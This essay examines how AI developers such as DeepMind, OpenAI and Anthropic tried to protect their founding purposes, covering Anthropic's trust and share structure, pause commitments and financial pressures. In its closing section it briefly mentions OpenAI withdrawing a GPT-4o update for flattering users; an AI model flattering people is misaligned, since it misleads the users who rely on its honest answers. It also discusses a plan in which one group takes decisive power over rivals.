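DeepMind's founders tried to protect their purpose by contract. Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought the company, but the board did little to restrain anyone, and Google never published the members' names.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered the kind of legal structure non-profits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little leverage, since it relied on Google for computers and money. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year.

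In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. Hassabis had once insisted on a ban on military uses, but two years after the merger he co-signed a post in which Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as the progress of authoritarian states, but outsiders can place little trust in a safeguard that lasts only as long as the person who created it still wants it.

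### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders looked for a safeguard that investors couldn't easily remove. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five people with no financial interest in the company who choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful soon.

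The trust can now elect four of the seven directors. According to a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), it must also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then act through the directors they chose. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to leave decisions about dangerous models to the board.

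Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names Amazon and Google among these partners. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

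These rules protect Anthropic well against impatient shareholders but less well against its own founders and staff. AI Lab Watch had complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms the company hadn't published. Fried welcomed such a power, arguing that trustees who can lose their position will avoid reckless moves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. In a crisis like OpenAI's, the staff could then defeat the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave.

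The trustees' backgrounds matter too. In October they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The trust might spot a conflict of interest quickly but still have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model was dangerous.

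The trust is not yet known to have overruled the founders on anything important. In February 2026, it didn't prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its general promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the change, as several outside critics did, so this is weak evidence that they lack power. But it does show that the trust won't necessarily hold the company to an earlier promise.

### How an exit closes

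Abandoning a strategy is easiest at the start, when the developer has the least evidence for doing so. In 2016 OpenAI's founders could have closed their laboratory and found other jobs within weeks. Ten years later, investors, employees and suppliers had made plans that depended on OpenAI's growth.

Investors without votes can still influence a developer by attaching conditions to their money. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could have halved that sum if the company had failed to restructure by the end of the year. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A developer that held back its best model could miss such a target just when it needed money to get through a pause.

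Anthropic would also have to pay its suppliers during a pause, and in 2023 it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one. The notes in Rijo's title help it pay for chips, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, it would owe another $3.8 billion after one year and a total of about $65 billion after five. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

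An AI company could afford a short pause in training, because it could keep selling its existing models and might rent its chips to someone else. But rivals have typically matched the leading model within about three months, and customers would start to leave soon after that.

Shares give employees a personal reason to oppose stopping. At OpenAI, they also gave former employees a reason to keep quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and dropped the condition.

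Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, which his figures imply is about 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, and each would keep more than $4 billion after the gifts.

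The mix of views among employees can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees think it may have to stop one day. If 30% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of their colleagues, then after three years they will make up under 11% of the original staff who remain, down from 20%. Hiring may reduce their share further, because people who think the laboratory shouldn't exist seldom apply. OpenAI lost cautious researchers when Anthropic's founders left and again in 2024. Anthropic may instead attract people who would support a pause, but they have all accepted that building frontier models is worthwhile.

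### Which arguments needed the exit

The forecast that larger models would keep improving needed neither a lasting purpose nor an exit. The strategies did, though they required different things.

| Argument | What the developer had to be able to do later | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI with everyone | Stop publishing once the technology became dangerous | OpenAI closed its best models, increasingly for commercial reasons |
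| End the danger with one decisive act | Abandon an unsafe project, or hand power back after success | Nobody had tried |
| Spend billions on larger models | Stop if safety research fell behind | OpenAI kept building |
| Release AI in steps | Withdraw a faulty model, and change plans if releases did more harm than good | OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update but kept its strategy |
| Build AGI while chips are scarce | Slow down at critical moments | Developers called for a joint slowdown but had taken on huge commitments |
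| Put a careful developer at the frontier | Pause, or give way to a safer project | Anthropic had narrowed its promise to pause, and OpenAI's newer principles didn't mention giving way |

The premise that developers can reverse their decisions has held for products but looks doubtful for whole strategies. OpenAI replaced the flattering model within days, and Anthropic kept a dangerous one from the public. No leading developer has reversed the decision to be at the frontier. That doesn't prove that none of them could, since most still think the decision was right. But OpenAI's board failed to replace even one executive, a much smaller change, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have moved away from promises that would have obliged them to fall behind even if their rivals made no similar sacrifice.

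The assumption that a company's purpose will last has a mixed record. OpenAI still has a non-profit in control and a committee that can stop a release, which is more than most companies would accept. But it broke a promise of computing power, which suggests that it puts products ahead of its purpose when both need scarce resources. Anthropic gave up government work to keep its limits on military use, so it has kept to its purpose once when doing so was expensive, though this didn't threaten its place at the frontier.

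The plan for a decisive act depends most on the group keeping its original purpose, because once it has stopped everyone else, no rival, regulator or investor could make it give up power. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he might keep absolute control as the company approached AGI "despite current intent to the contrary". They were writing about one man, but any group that plans to take such power and then return it is also predicting that its own intentions will last.
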